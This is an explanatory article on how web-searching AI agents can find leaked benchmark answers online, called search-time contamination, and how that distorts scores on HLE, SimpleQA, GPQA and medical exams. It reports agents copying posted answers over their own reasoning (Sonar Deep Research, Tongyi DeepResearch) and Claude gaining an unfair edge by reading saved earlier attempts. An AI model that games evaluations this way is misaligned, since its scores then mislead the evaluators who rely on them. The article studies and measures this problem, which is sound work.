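# When an Answer Found Online Counts as a Solution in Tests of AI Systems

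## Open-book and closed-book tests, and what a score is meant to show

Companies and independent evaluators measure AI language models by giving them fixed sets of questions and counting the correct answers. Models can now search the web, and many of these tests allow them to. The questions in public tests are usually on the web too, often next to their answers, so a model that searches may find the very question it is trying to answer. Some evaluators count a correct answer found this way as competent research, while others count it as copying.

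Suppose a test asks for the temperature, to the nearest degree Celsius, at which water boils 3,000 metres above sea level. The answer is 90. A model could recall that number from the text it was trained on. It could calculate it, knowing that air pressure at that height is about 70% of its sea-level value and that water boils when its vapour pressure matches the pressure of the surrounding air. It could find an engineering table online that lists boiling points by pressure, work out which pressure applies and look up the matching entry. Or it could find a page of physics flashcards containing this exact question and its answer, and copy the answer. A marker who sees only the final answer would give the same score in all four cases.

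### The parts of a test

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a scoring method, that people use to compare models. Its answer key is the set of reference answers, in the original file or any copy, including one on a third party's website.

An agent is a language model that takes several steps with tools, such as searching, opening pages and running code. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent evaluates the model together with the software that carries out its requests. The same model can therefore do better or worse depending on which search tool it uses.

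A transcript records an agent's searches, the pages it opened and, where the developer shows it, its reasoning during one attempt. In the boiling-point example, a transcript would show whether the agent had opened the engineering table or the flashcards. It would help much less in telling memory from reasoning, since a model can write out a derivation for a number it had memorised. Anthropic advises against taking any score at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts behind it.

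### Where "open-book" and "closed-book" come from

A model's closed-book score is what it gets without search or other tools, using only what it learned in training. Its open-book score is what it gets when it may search or browse during the test. Both terms come from school exams and entered AI through research on question answering between about 2017 and 2020.

At the start of that period, machines usually answered factual questions by looking the answers up. Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017), in *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*, built a two-part system called DrQA. The first part compared the words of a question with more than five million Wikipedia articles and returned the five closest matches. The second, a neural network, read those five and picked out the stretch of text most likely to be the answer. On one set of questions, the five articles contained the answer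 77.8% of the time, so the second part could answer at most that share correctly. Finding the answer in Wikipedia was the task DrQA was given, so it would not have been considered cheating.

Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues (2018), in *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?*, took the examination analogy more literally. Their benchmark, OpenBookQA, has a "book" of 1,326 elementary science facts and about 6,000 multiple-choice questions. The book includes the fact that metals conduct electricity, but the test taker has to know from everyday life that a suit of armour is made of metal, and combine the two. To prevent questions from being answered by lookup alone, the question writers ran each draft through a simple retrieval program and rewrote any that the program got right. In a good open-book exam at school, too, students can't simply copy the answer from the book.

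Two years later, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) introduced a closed-book version in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*. They gave a language model called T5 only the question, so any fact it used had to come from its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that hold what the model has learned. They called the task "closed-book question answering" and compared the model to a student who must memorise everything before the test. On WebQuestions, a set drawn from people's web queries, the largest version of T5 scored 42.8%, just ahead of the best retrieval system in the comparison at 42.4%.

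Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, then combined the two designs by letting a model draw on both its parameters and retrieved Wikipedia passages. By then, the results table used the labels "closed book" and "open book". On Natural Questions, a collection of real search-engine queries, the best closed-book model scored 36.6% and the new open-book system scored 44.5%. The open-book system still answered correctly 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, so an open-book score measures a mixture of search and memory.

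### One question, three abilities

Whether the mixture is a problem depends on what the test's makers wanted to learn. Psychologists and education researchers call the ability a test is meant to measure a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts constructs with height, which can be measured directly. Researchers have to infer a construct such as mathematical reasoning from performance on tasks that seem to need it. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct and not something else.

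School exams often fail to show what they are meant to show. Suppose a history teacher sets an essay to find out whether the class understands the causes of the First World War. One pupil gets the question the night before and memorises someone else's essay. The essay deserves its high mark, but the teacher would be wrong to conclude from it that the pupil understands the causes of the war.

AI benchmarks are often unclear about what they measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review of 445 benchmarks by 29 experts. About 78% of the benchmarks defined the ability they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. The paper also recommends stating what does not count as the ability, for instance that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning.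 Without such a statement, an evaluator who finds a flashcard page in a transcript has little basis for deciding whether the answer counts as a solution.

The boiling-point question could test at least three abilities. If it tests whether a model knows the fact, recalling "90" is a success, and any search invalidates the result, even a careful reading of the engineering table. If it tests whether the model can reason to the answer, recalling "90" is a false positive, as is copying it, and the question would be better if it used a height that appears in no textbook. If it tests whether the model can find the answer, the model is supposed to search, and recalling "90" is again a false positive.

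Medical schools have faced the same problem with human students. Davies, McLean and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of factual recall and higher-order cognitive domains*, compared a closed-book exam that 320 students sat in 2019 with one that 337 students sat at home in 2020, during the pandemic, with free access to the internet. They analysed factual-recall questions separately from questions that required higher-order thinking, because recall is the part a search engine might replace.

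AI evaluators have tended to be less careful when they switch search on. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) argues that the popular knowledge benchmarks were never designed to measure searching. Their questions do not necessarily require recent or hard-to-find information, and their scoring does not assess how well an agent searches. Turning on web access changes what a benchmark measures, even though its name stays the same. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model Grok 4 scored 25.4% without web access and 38.6% with it on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. The two scores cannot show how much of this large gain came from reading sources and how much from finding answers posted online.

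The text an open-book model is given affects its accuracy even when nobody has posted the question online. *NanoKnow* (2026), a study of small language models, gave them either a general web passage that contained the answer or the original paragraph that came with the question. Every model was more accurate with the original paragraph. The study compares the web passage to a textbook and the original paragraph to an answer booklet.

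A single total score can hide how much a system relies on memory. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) measured this in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*. They compared the test questions in three standard benchmarks with each benchmark's training questions. Roughly 30% of the test questions had a near-duplicate in the training set, usually differing by a word or two. They then split the scores by whether the training set contained the same question, only the same answer, or neither. The percentages of correct answers on Natural Questions were as follows:

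| System | All questions | Same question in training | Only the answer in training | Neither in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder (open-book) | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| T5, 11 billion parameters (closed-book) | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART (closed-book) | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Nearest neighbour (copies a stored answer) | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

The nearest-neighbour program in the bottom row finds the training question most similar to the test question and returns that question's answer, so it can only give answers that appear in the training data. Yet its total score is level with that of BART, a neural language model. Some of the decline in scores from left to right probably reflects harder questions, since common answers such as country names appear less often in the last column. But difficulty alone would not explain why the nearest-neighbour program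 matches BART.

### Contamination in training and contamination during the test

The overlap in that table is an example of training contamination, which means that test questions or answers were in the data used to train a model. Search-time contamination, a term Han and colleagues introduced, occurs during the test, when an agent retrieves material that is derived from the test itself and reveals an answer. The flashcard page would count if someone had copied it from the benchmark, but the engineering table would not, because it wasn't derived from the test and leaves the agent with work to do.

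An evaluator can prevent search-time contamination, where the model finds the answer on a web page, by blocking the page or turning off search. Turning off search does not remove training contamination, because the answer is already in the model's parameters, so a closed-book score can be just as inflated as an open-book one.

An agent that copies an answer from a web page usually leaves the page's address in its transcript, while a memorised answer leaves no such record. Roberts and colleagues noted in 2020 that open-book systems have the advantage of typically giving some indication of what they consulted, whereas a model like T5 spreads its knowledge through its parameters in a way nobody can readily inspect. An outsider who suspects training contamination generally has to infer it from patterns in the scores.

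The difference that evaluators can most easily overlook is timing. What a model learned in training is fixed once training stops, but the web keeps growing. A benchmark whose answers were not online in January may have them on a dozen sites by June, and the same agent could then score higher even though the model has not improved. Both kinds of contamination can also occur in a single attempt, when an agent finds a posted answer to a question its model had already memorised.

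### Judging by results, or by what a score predicts

One argument for counting found answers is that people look things up at work. It is normal for an engineer to look up a boiling point, and deriving it would waste the employer's money. According to the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM, 2017), physicians made the same argument when they asked for an open-book version of its certification exam, because they look things up every day when they diagnose and treat patients.

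Anthropic says it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". Agents regularly find valid approaches that a test's designers did not foresee, and a grader that requires particular steps marks those approaches wrong. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, failed a flight-booking task as written because it found a loophole in the booking policy, even though its solution was better for the customer than the expected one.

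On the opposing side, Wang and colleagues argue that an agent that takes its answers from leaked test material will generalise poorly to questions whose answers are not on the web. Bean and colleagues describe the items in a benchmark as, in effect, a sample from a much larger set of possible items. The evaluator already has the answer to every item in the sample, so a score is useful only as evidence about questions outside it. The comparison with a colleague therefore fails, because a colleague who looks something up gives the office an answer it did not have before.

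The prediction argument is persuasive, though Wang and colleagues include poor generalisation in their description of search-time contamination rather than measuring it. A direct test would compare agents' scores on posted questions with their scores on equally hard questions that nobody has posted. The closest parallel is the Natural Questions table, where T5's score fell from 77.2% on repeated questions to 9.4% when neither question nor answer had appeared in training. Those figures concern memorised answers, but an agent that copies from a web page has the same weakness, because it has nothing to copy when the page does not exist.

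The argument from results is also narrower than it first appears. The physicians' request led to a randomised trial, *Effect of access to an electronic medical resource on performance* (2017), to find out whether an open-book exam would still separate doctors of high and low ability. The 825 participating doctors took the exam under closed-book or open-book conditions. Those in the open-book conditions could consult UpToDate, a clinical reference work, but not an answer key. The comparison with working professionals therefore supports the agent that reads the engineering table much more than the one that copies the flashcard. Anthropic draws a similar limit in the same guide, where it writes that passing a task should require solving the problem, and that Claude gained an unfair advantage in some internal tests by looking through the saved history of earlier attempts.

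Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, define cheating on an evaluation by the damage to the measurement rather than by whether the model behaved badly. In the centre's account, which NIST published in 2025, validity depends on the evaluator's intent, so a model can produce a misleading score without breaking any stated rule. They also raise a concern about fairness. If one model works through the problem as the evaluator intended and another takes the posted answer, a ranking by total score penalises the first model.

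## Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and GPQA taken with web search

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), SimpleQA and GPQA are widely used exams for AI models. Companies first gave them to models without internet access, and later to agents that could search the web. By then, copies of the questions and answers were online. In August 2025, Han and colleagues at the data company Scale AI published a study of how often agents found those copies and how much their scores rose as a result.

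### What the exam writers assumed about search

For GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), published in 2024, Rein and colleagues had experts in biology, physics and chemistry write 448 questions with four answer options each. "Google-proof" meant that a capable person from another field should fail even with a search engine, and they tested this on people. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises their finding that skilled non-experts scored only 34%, despite spending more than 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access. Guessing would have earned 25%. People who had a PhD in the relevant field, or were working towards one, scored 65%, or 74% without the questions they later identified as flawed. Many evaluators now use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

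The non-experts could not find or work out most of the answers in the time they spent. The answers may still have been on the web, in papers that an expert might have known to open. The non-experts also took the test before it was public, so there was no copy of it to find.

SimpleQA has almost the opposite design, because every answer in it is on the web. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI put together its 4,326 short questions. One example is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Each question's writer had to link to a page supporting the answer. A second person then answered the question independently, and it stayed in only if the two answers matched and the sources came from at least two websites. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions. When a third person answered a random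 1,000 questions from the full set, 94.4% of the answers matched the answer key.

SimpleQA is difficult because models have to remember obscure facts. Question writers saw four answers from OpenAI's own models to each draft, and could keep the draft only if at least one answer was wrong. Wei and colleagues wanted to learn whether models "know what they know", so the grader has a separate category for questions that a model declines to answer. One of their examples is a reply telling the user to browse the internet. They also required every question to be answerable as of 31 December 2023, so that they could evaluate all models with training data up to that date equally. Neither choice would make much sense for a model that could search. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a corrected set of 1,000 questions, has a subtitle that explicitly describes it as a measure of "parametric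 knowledge", meaning facts stored in a model's parameters.

The rule for HLE is harder to determine. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, collected from nearly 1,000 contributors. One question asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Contributors had to submit "non-searchable" questions, so that models could not succeed through memorisation or simple retrieval.

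Two rounds of reviewers applied this rule. In the first, a question scored zero if it was searchable on the web. In the second, a question whose answer was easy to find online scored 3 on a scale from 0 to 6, and the instructions defined "found online" as found through a simple search. Answers in research papers, journals and books were still acceptable.

That distinction worked well enough for the models Phan and colleagues had in mind, which could not search. They told reviewers to mark down questions that needed a calculator or computer code, because the models under test had no such tools. An agent that can open dozens of papers in a few minutes is much closer to the patient reader.

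After releasing the exam, Phan and colleagues checked it for searchable questions. They gave the questions to models with and without search, including the Sonar models from the search company Perplexity. They then reviewed by hand each question that a model answered correctly only when it could search, and removed those whose answers were easy to find. Removing them hardly changed the scores of leading models. But the check could only cover what was online when they ran it, and people kept uploading copies of the exam.

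### How the Scale AI study looked for copies

Ziwen Han, first author on the Scale AI study, was also a lead author on HLE. Han and colleagues count a clue about an answer as search-time contamination only if it exists "by virtue of being derived from the evaluation set itself". By that definition, a 1990 journal article on the hummingbird's tendons would be a legitimate source, while a 2025 blog post containing the HLE question and its answer would be contamination.

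The study looked for copies on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share models and datasets. The official copies of HLE and GPQA there are "gated", meaning users must obtain access before seeing the questions. But anyone with access can upload the data again without the gate, and several people had. Some had also removed the canary string, a distinctive piece of text that lets developers recognise a benchmark and keep it out of training data.

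Han and colleagues tested three Perplexity agents, Sonar Pro, Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Deep Research, between 15 May and 15 June 2025. They used default settings and the same prompts that models without search receive. They chose Perplexity because its interface lets testers block websites, allow only certain ones, or restrict results by date. They also tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but these almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, perhaps because their search tools could not read the site's dataset previews. The study's contamination rates are therefore for Perplexity's agents in mid-2025, and other companies' agents could have had very different rates.

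To detect contamination, they recorded the address of every page that an agent retrieved. A short program marked a question as contaminated if an address contained "huggingface" together with a form of the exam's name: "hle", "gpqa" or one of three spellings of SimpleQA. The program did not read the pages themselves. These are the results, leaving out attempts that ended in a software failure:

| Agent | HLE | SimpleQA | GPQA |
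|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 84 of 2,500 (3.36%) | 52 of 4,326 (1.20%) | 42 of 1,792 (2.34%) |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 86 of 2,497 (3.44%) | 48 of 4,326 (1.11%) | 34 of 1,792 (1.90%) |
| Sonar Deep Research | 80 of 2,379 (3.36%) | 43 of 4,326 (0.99%) | 74 of 1,781 (4.15%) |

The GPQA totals are higher than 448 because each agent took that exam four times. The study's headline figure of about 3% fits HLE and, on average, GPQA, but is too high for SimpleQA.

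Checking addresses is a crude method that can miss copies and count the wrong pages. It misses copies on every website other than Hugging Face, as well as copies on Hugging Face that have an unrelated name. The published code is also case-sensitive, so it would miss an address containing "SimpleQA" unless someone had converted the addresses to lowercase first. It would wrongly count a page about HLE that does not show the question at hand, or even a Hugging Face page about athletes, since "athlete" contains "hle". The missed copies are probably the larger problem. Han and colleagues name the narrowness of the detector as the main limitation of their work.

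### What the copies did to accuracy

The transcripts leave little doubt that some copying took place. In one, Sonar Deep Research worked out a wrong answer to an HLE question, found a copy of the exam on Hugging Face, compared its own answer with the copy's and submitted the copy's.

On HLE, accuracy was more than 10 points higher on contaminated questions than on clean ones for Sonar Pro, and 20 points higher for Sonar Deep Research. On SimpleQA, Sonar Pro and Sonar Reasoning Pro answered every contaminated question correctly, about 7 points better than on clean ones, but the samples are too small for the difference to be statistically significant. Sonar Deep Research did only 1.3 points better on contaminated SimpleQA questions. On GPQA, agents did no better on contaminated questions, and sometimes did slightly worse.

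A weakness of this comparison is that the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty. Questions on popular subjects might be both easier to answer and more likely to lead an agent to a copy, which would make copying look more useful than it was. Copying could also look less useful than it was if agents search longer on hard questions and so find more copies.

To rule out question difficulty as an explanation, Han and colleagues gave the agents the same contaminated questions again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by about 15%. The rerun also showed an effect for Sonar Deep Research on GPQA, where the first comparison had shown none. This suggests that the agent had found copies mainly for harder questions. The size of the fall is uncertain because each agent had only about 80 contaminated HLE questions. With 80 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about plus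 or minus 11 percentage points.

### Five search conditions and what they separate

Blocking Hugging Face removes one source of copies, but the exams could also have leaked through research papers, blogs and other websites. To estimate how much these contributed, Han and colleagues ran the exams under five conditions. In the default condition, the agent could search the whole web. In the others, it could not search at all, could search everything except Hugging Face, could search only Hugging Face, or could see only pages dated before the exam's release. Each condition means little by itself, but the difference between two of them isolates the effect of a particular set of pages:

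| Comparison | What it isolates | Result on HLE and SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Default and no search | Everything the agent gains from the web | Large gain from search |
| Default and Hugging Face blocked | What Hugging Face adds to the rest of the web | Small fall when blocked |
| Hugging Face only and no search | The most that Hugging Face alone could add | Hugging Face alone scored well below pre-release pages |
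| Default and pre-release pages | Pages published after the exam, including its copies | Lower without the later pages, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research on HLE |
| Pre-release pages and no search | Material that existed before the exam did | Large gain from the older pages |

Sonar Deep Research scored roughly three times as high on Humanity's Last Exam with search as without it, and more than twice as high on SimpleQA. GPQA scores barely changed under any condition.

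The last row of the table is the best evidence that the agents did a good deal of real research. Agents limited to pages written before the exam was published, which can't be copies of it, still scored well above their closed-book scores. An answer on an older page may be very easy to find, as it usually is for SimpleQA, but finding it isn't search-time contamination.

This evidence depends on Perplexity's date filter, which uses the date recorded for each page and may let through pages that have no recorded date. If some of those pages were copies of the exam, the older pages would look more useful than they were. The fall in scores from the default condition to pre-release pages gives only a rough upper limit on copying. The pages published after the exam include copies and discussions of its questions, but also ordinary new articles that happen to contain an answer.

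GPQA was Google-proof for these agents too, but for a different reason than Rein and colleagues intended. The non-experts in their test searched and failed because they lacked the expertise to find or use what was online. The agents gained little from searching, and Han and colleagues suggest this was because the models could already answer most of the questions unaided.

### How much of the gain was copying

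The effect of the detected copies on a whole exam score is the share of questions affected multiplied by the change in accuracy on those questions. Sonar Pro found copies for 84 of the 2,500 HLE questions, or 3.36%. If its accuracy on those questions falls by 15 percentage points when Hugging Face is blocked, it loses about 13 correct answers, and its total score falls by 0.0336 × 15, or about 0.5 points.

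This calculation treats the 15 as percentage points. Han and colleagues write "approximately 15%", but they plot the result as a difference in accuracy, which is normally measured in points. If they meant that accuracy fell by 15% of its original value, the effect on the total would be smaller than half a point. They also don't give a separate figure for each exam, so 15 is only an approximation for HLE. Even if Sonar Pro would have answered all 84 questions wrongly without the copies, its score would fall by only 3.36 points.

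Suppose, for illustration, that search tripled an agent's score from 7% to 21%. Half a point of detected copying would account for less than 4% of that 14-point gain. The rest would come from a mixture of research and undetected copying, and the study cannot determine how much each contributed.

Half a point could change a ranking if two systems were close. Han and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 led its o4-mini by only 2.2 points on HLE. The detected copies would probably not have reversed that order, although 3.36 points would have. Their main argument is about trust, since an evaluator who has not checked for copies doesn't know whether the effect is half a point or ten. They also expect the problem to grow, because publishing an agent's search records may also publish the exam's answers.

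Errors in the answer key also complicate scoring. From expert reviews of samples of HLE, Phan and colleagues estimated that reviewers disagreed with the official answer on 15.4% of the public questions. If an official answer is wrong, an agent that copies the answer key will get the mark and one that researches the question properly will lose it, so copying can earn a higher score than complete mastery of the subject would.

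### Whether to give these exams to agents that search

Han and colleagues conclude that traditional exams of this kind are "fundamentally unsuitable for evaluating search-augmented systems" because they were not designed to measure searching. They recommend tests built for search agents, such as BrowseComp and Mind2Web 2. They also warn that a developer who optimizes a search agent only for the older exams may be working on the wrong thing.

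The usual reply is that people use these systems with search on, so a score without search describes a product that few of them use. The video-call company Zoom runs *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, and its first reason for a separate ranking is that Scale AI's official one leaves out tools. Anthropic also treats HLE as a search test. Its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's testing, lists HLE under "Agentic search", next to BrowseComp.

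Which side is right depends on the exam. Search turns SimpleQA from a test of memory into a simple lookup exercise. Sonar Pro and Sonar Reasoning Pro got about 93% of the clean questions right, close to the 94.4% scored by the person who checked OpenAI's answer key. Such a score is a poor measure of how well a model can tell what it knows. GPQA is a poor test of search because search made almost no difference to the scores.

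The reply is much stronger for HLE. Search made a large difference there, and the second-round reviewers had accepted answers that someone could find in research papers. An agent that reads an anatomy paper to answer the hummingbird question is doing what a good research assistant would do. The open-book score still measures something different from the closed-book score, and it is useful only if the evaluator keeps the exam itself out of the search results. Han and colleagues are right that HLE cannot isolate search skill, since a model may answer from memory, but it can show how well a system answers expert questions when it can look things up.

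### HLE scores in 2026

When Phan and colleagues first tested leading models on HLE, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%, both without tools. The scores below are from 2026. A dash means the comparison included only a score with tools.

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 65.0% |
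| Claude Fable 5 | – | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 63.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 57.2% |

The Mythos Preview scores come from Anthropic's April 2026 system card, which is summarised on a web page also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. In the run with tools, the model could search the web, open pages, run code and process up to three million tokens (short pieces of text) in total. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss HLE. It also had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, review every transcript for answers taken from such sources, and counted confirmed cases as wrong. The Mythos 5 scores come from a list a reader posted in an online discussion of Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for that model and Claude Fable 5.

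The other four scores are from a table that OpenAI published when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The table's scores are reproduced in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article about the launch, and in a blog post by the AI company Vellum. Both label the row only "with tools", without specifying which tools the models had or whether anyone had blocked copies of the exam. noze mentions another test in which a score rose from 63 to 99 after the software was changed. Different search tools or different precautions against copying could likewise explain part of the almost 8-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

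Smaller gaps in the table are even harder to interpret. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 are 0.2 points apart, a difference of five answers out of 2,500. In 2025, Sonar Pro gained about 13 correct answers from the Hugging Face copies.

Tools add less to scores on Humanity's Last Exam than they used to. In 2025, web access and running code together raised Grok 4's score by 13.2 points, from 25.4% without tools. Tools added 7.9 points for Mythos Preview and 5.5 for Mythos 5, and some of that gain may also have come from running code rather than searching. Newer models may be able to recall or work out more of the answers by themselves. Blocking websites and reviewing transcripts may also have removed some copied answers from the later scores. Training contamination could have narrowed the gap too, by raising the scores without tools, because the questions have been public since January 2025.

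## Medical exam questions and the pages that give their answers away

In June 2026, Wang and colleagues published tests of research agents on six sets of mostly medical questions. They checked the pages the agents found and graded the content by how much it revealed about the answer. Han and colleagues checked web addresses, which could not show whether a page gave the answer to the question.

They chose medicine because exam-preparation sites, flashcard collections and forums widely reproduce its exam questions. Many of these pages are older than the benchmarks. In *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, Jin, Pan and colleagues describe building the benchmark MedQA by scraping websites, including Medbullets, that offer practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions* (2024) introduced another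 of the six sets, with 308 questions taken from links that Medbullets posted on X.

An agent that finds such a page has found the source of the benchmark rather than a copy of it. Han and colleagues' definition of search-time contamination covers only material derived from the test, so it would exclude these pages. Wang and colleagues widen the definition to include content that closely overlaps with the test. Sources and copies distort the score in the same way but need different remedies. Restricting an agent to pages older than the benchmark would block copies of it, but not the original question bank.

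### Three grades of leak

One MedQA question describes a 27-year-old man who has had pain when urinating for three days and recently had unprotected sex on a trip to Cancun. The correct option is *Chlamydia trachomatis*. An agent given this question might search the web for the man's symptoms.

The mildest grade, which Wang and colleagues call "benchmark metadata leakage," occurs when a search result's address contains a benchmark's name or belongs to a site that often hosts exam questions. A link to MedQA's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data, would count even if the agent never opened it.

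Question-context leakage occurs when the agent opens a page that has the question's wording, or the passage the question is based on, but no answer. An example would be an unanswered forum post in which a student copies out the case and asks for help.

Explicit answer leakage means a page has the question and its answer together, like a flashcard with the man's case on one side and "*Chlamydia trachomatis*" on the other. In one transcript, the agent Tongyi DeepResearch was reasoning through a MedQA case when it opened a page on the homework site Chegg that gave the answer. It dropped its own reasoning and adopted that answer.

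### How well the detector works

Wang and colleagues detect metadata leakage by comparing web addresses with a list of patterns. Some patterns are specific, such as "medqa", but others are ordinary words, including "quiz", "question" and "test". Three-quarters of the questions in MedMCQA, which come from Indian medical entrance exams, produced at least one match, though many of those matches were probably harmless.

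A program checks for question-context leakage by measuring the longest stretch of text that a page shares with the question. Explicit answer leakage is harder to detect, so Wang and colleagues use another language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, as a judge. The judge receives the question, the correct answer and the text the agent retrieved.

The prompt in the paper's appendix lets the judge report contamination only if the page contains long verbatim passages from the question and pairs them with the correct answer. A similar case with a patient of a different age doesn't count, nor does the exact question without an answer, or a clinical guideline from which the agent could deduce the answer. The prompt therefore separates a copied answer from ordinary evidence. It is much stricter than the paper's description of the judge's job, which is to decide whether the text provides "direct evidence for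 the answer". Taken literally, that description would also cover any good textbook.

The judge is asked whether an AI system bypassed genuine reasoning, but it is given only the search results, not the agent's reasoning. It therefore can't establish that the agent used the copy.

Because the judge requires verbatim text, it will also miss reworded questions. For *MedXpertQA*, Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025) took questions from public exams and textbooks. Partly to reduce leakage, they had language models rephrase the questions and expanded the answer options to as many as ten. A website could still show the original case and its answer, and an agent could easily match it to the reworded question, but the judge would have to call the page legitimate. The detector found an explicit leak for only 23 of the 2,450 MedXpertQA questions that Wang and colleagues used, but the true number could be much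 higher.

People checked some of the judge's verdicts on turns, the steps in which the agent reasons and then searches, opens a page or answers. On MedQA, the judge's precision, the share of flagged turns that really were leaks, was 94.9% (37 of 39). Nobody looked for leaks it had missed there, so its recall, the share of real leaks that it flagged, is unknown. On the first 160 Medbullets questions, precision was 100% and recall was 83.3%. The judge flagged only ten turns in the whole Medbullets set, so it must have caught either five of six leaks or ten of twelve in those questions. False alarms seem to be rare, but there is very little evidence about how many leaks the judge misses.

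### What search added to the scores

Wang and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Tongyi DeepResearch, an openly available agent that records every search, page and reasoning step. They tested it with and without web search. For MedMCQA and the medical subjects of MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, they dropped the shorter half of the questions, which were more likely to need only recall. HLE-149 is a checked set of biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

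| Question set | Questions | Correct without search | Correct with search | Questions with an explicit answer leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 89.00% | 91.28% | 34 (2.7%) |
| MMLU (medical) | 544 | 91.96% | 94.86% | 42 (7.7%) |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 72.47% | 87.34% | 507 (24.3%) |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 28.45% | 40.61% | 23 (0.9%) |
| HLE-149 | 149 | 15.44% | 24.83% | 3 (2.0%) |
| Medbullets | 298 | 73.15% | 76.17% | 9 (3.0%) |

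The two largest gains were on MedXpertQA and MedMCQA, and leaks appear to have contributed more to the second. On MedXpertQA, search added 12 points, but the detected leaks could account for less than one of them even if Tongyi had copied all 23 answers. On MedMCQA, leaks affected almost a quarter of the questions. Tongyi got about 95% of those right, compared with about 85% of the rest. If it would also have got about 85% of the leaked questions right without the answer pages, those pages account for about 2.5 points of its gain of almost 15. If the leaked questions were much harder than the others, the pages contributed more.

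Wang and colleagues' main result is that contamination inflates scores by up to 4% on the questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This figure appears to be the difference between Tongyi's score on all 149 questions, 24.8%, and its score on the 77 where the detector found nothing suspicious, 20.8%. But only three of the 149 had an explicit answer leak, which could add at most about 2 points. The rest of the difference comes from questions where the agent saw a suspicious address or the question's wording, neither of which gives the answer away.

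### Before and after a leak

Wang and colleagues also compared the agent's answer on the turn when a leak occurred with its answer on the next turn. After an explicit answer leak, accuracy rose from 7.7% to 89.7% on MedQA, from 17.9% to 82.1% on MMLU, and from 8% to 48% on MedXpertQA.

The 7.7% figure counts a turn as wrong if the agent has not yet offered an answer, which is usually the case early in an attempt. Tongyi scores 89% on MedQA without search, so it would probably have answered most of these questions correctly in the end. The jump therefore mainly reflects how quickly the agent commits to an answer once it has found one, rather than how many extra questions it gets right.

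The hazard ratio measures this speed by comparing the agent's chance of reaching its first correct answer on a given turn after a leak with its chance without a leak. A ratio of 2 means twice as likely, and anything below 1 means less likely. For explicit answer leaks, the ratio was 4.2 on MedQA and ranged from 2.2 on Medbullets to 8.9 on HLE-149. The HLE-149 figure is based on three questions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.5 to 32.

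Some of the agent's mistakes are better evidence of copying than these averages. When Jin, Pan and colleagues built MedQA, they shuffled the answer options and deleted one wrong option from each US question, so option C on a website may not be option C in the benchmark. Wang and colleagues found that a different order of options could mislead the agent at first, though it might correct itself a turn or two later. An agent that had worked out the diagnosis from the symptoms would have no reason to be misled by how a website lettered the options.

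Benchmark names had no comparable benefit. After a suspicious address appeared in the search results, accuracy on the next turn fell on all six sets, and the hazard ratio was below 1 on five of them, as low as 0.45 on MMLU. Part of this may be another effect of the counting rule, since an agent that has just received search results will often open one before it answers. Tongyi's final score was lower for questions with a suspicious address than for those without one on MedQA (88.0% against 92.8%) and MedMCQA, but higher on the other four sets.

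Seeing a benchmark's name in a list of links is unlikely to make an agent worse at medicine. More likely, harder questions led to longer searches, a complication Han and colleagues also faced. This is a problem for the whole comparison, because Wang and colleagues assume the groups of questions they compare are equally hard.

Wang and colleagues' own results make that assumption doubtful. On MedMCQA, Tongyi got 84.4% right when it had seen only a suspicious web address, but 61.7% when it had also found the question's wording without an answer. Seeing the question again should not lower accuracy by nearly 23 points, so those questions were probably harder to begin with. Tongyi had also answered every question without search. The researchers could have checked this by splitting those scores into the same groups, but they report only the totals.

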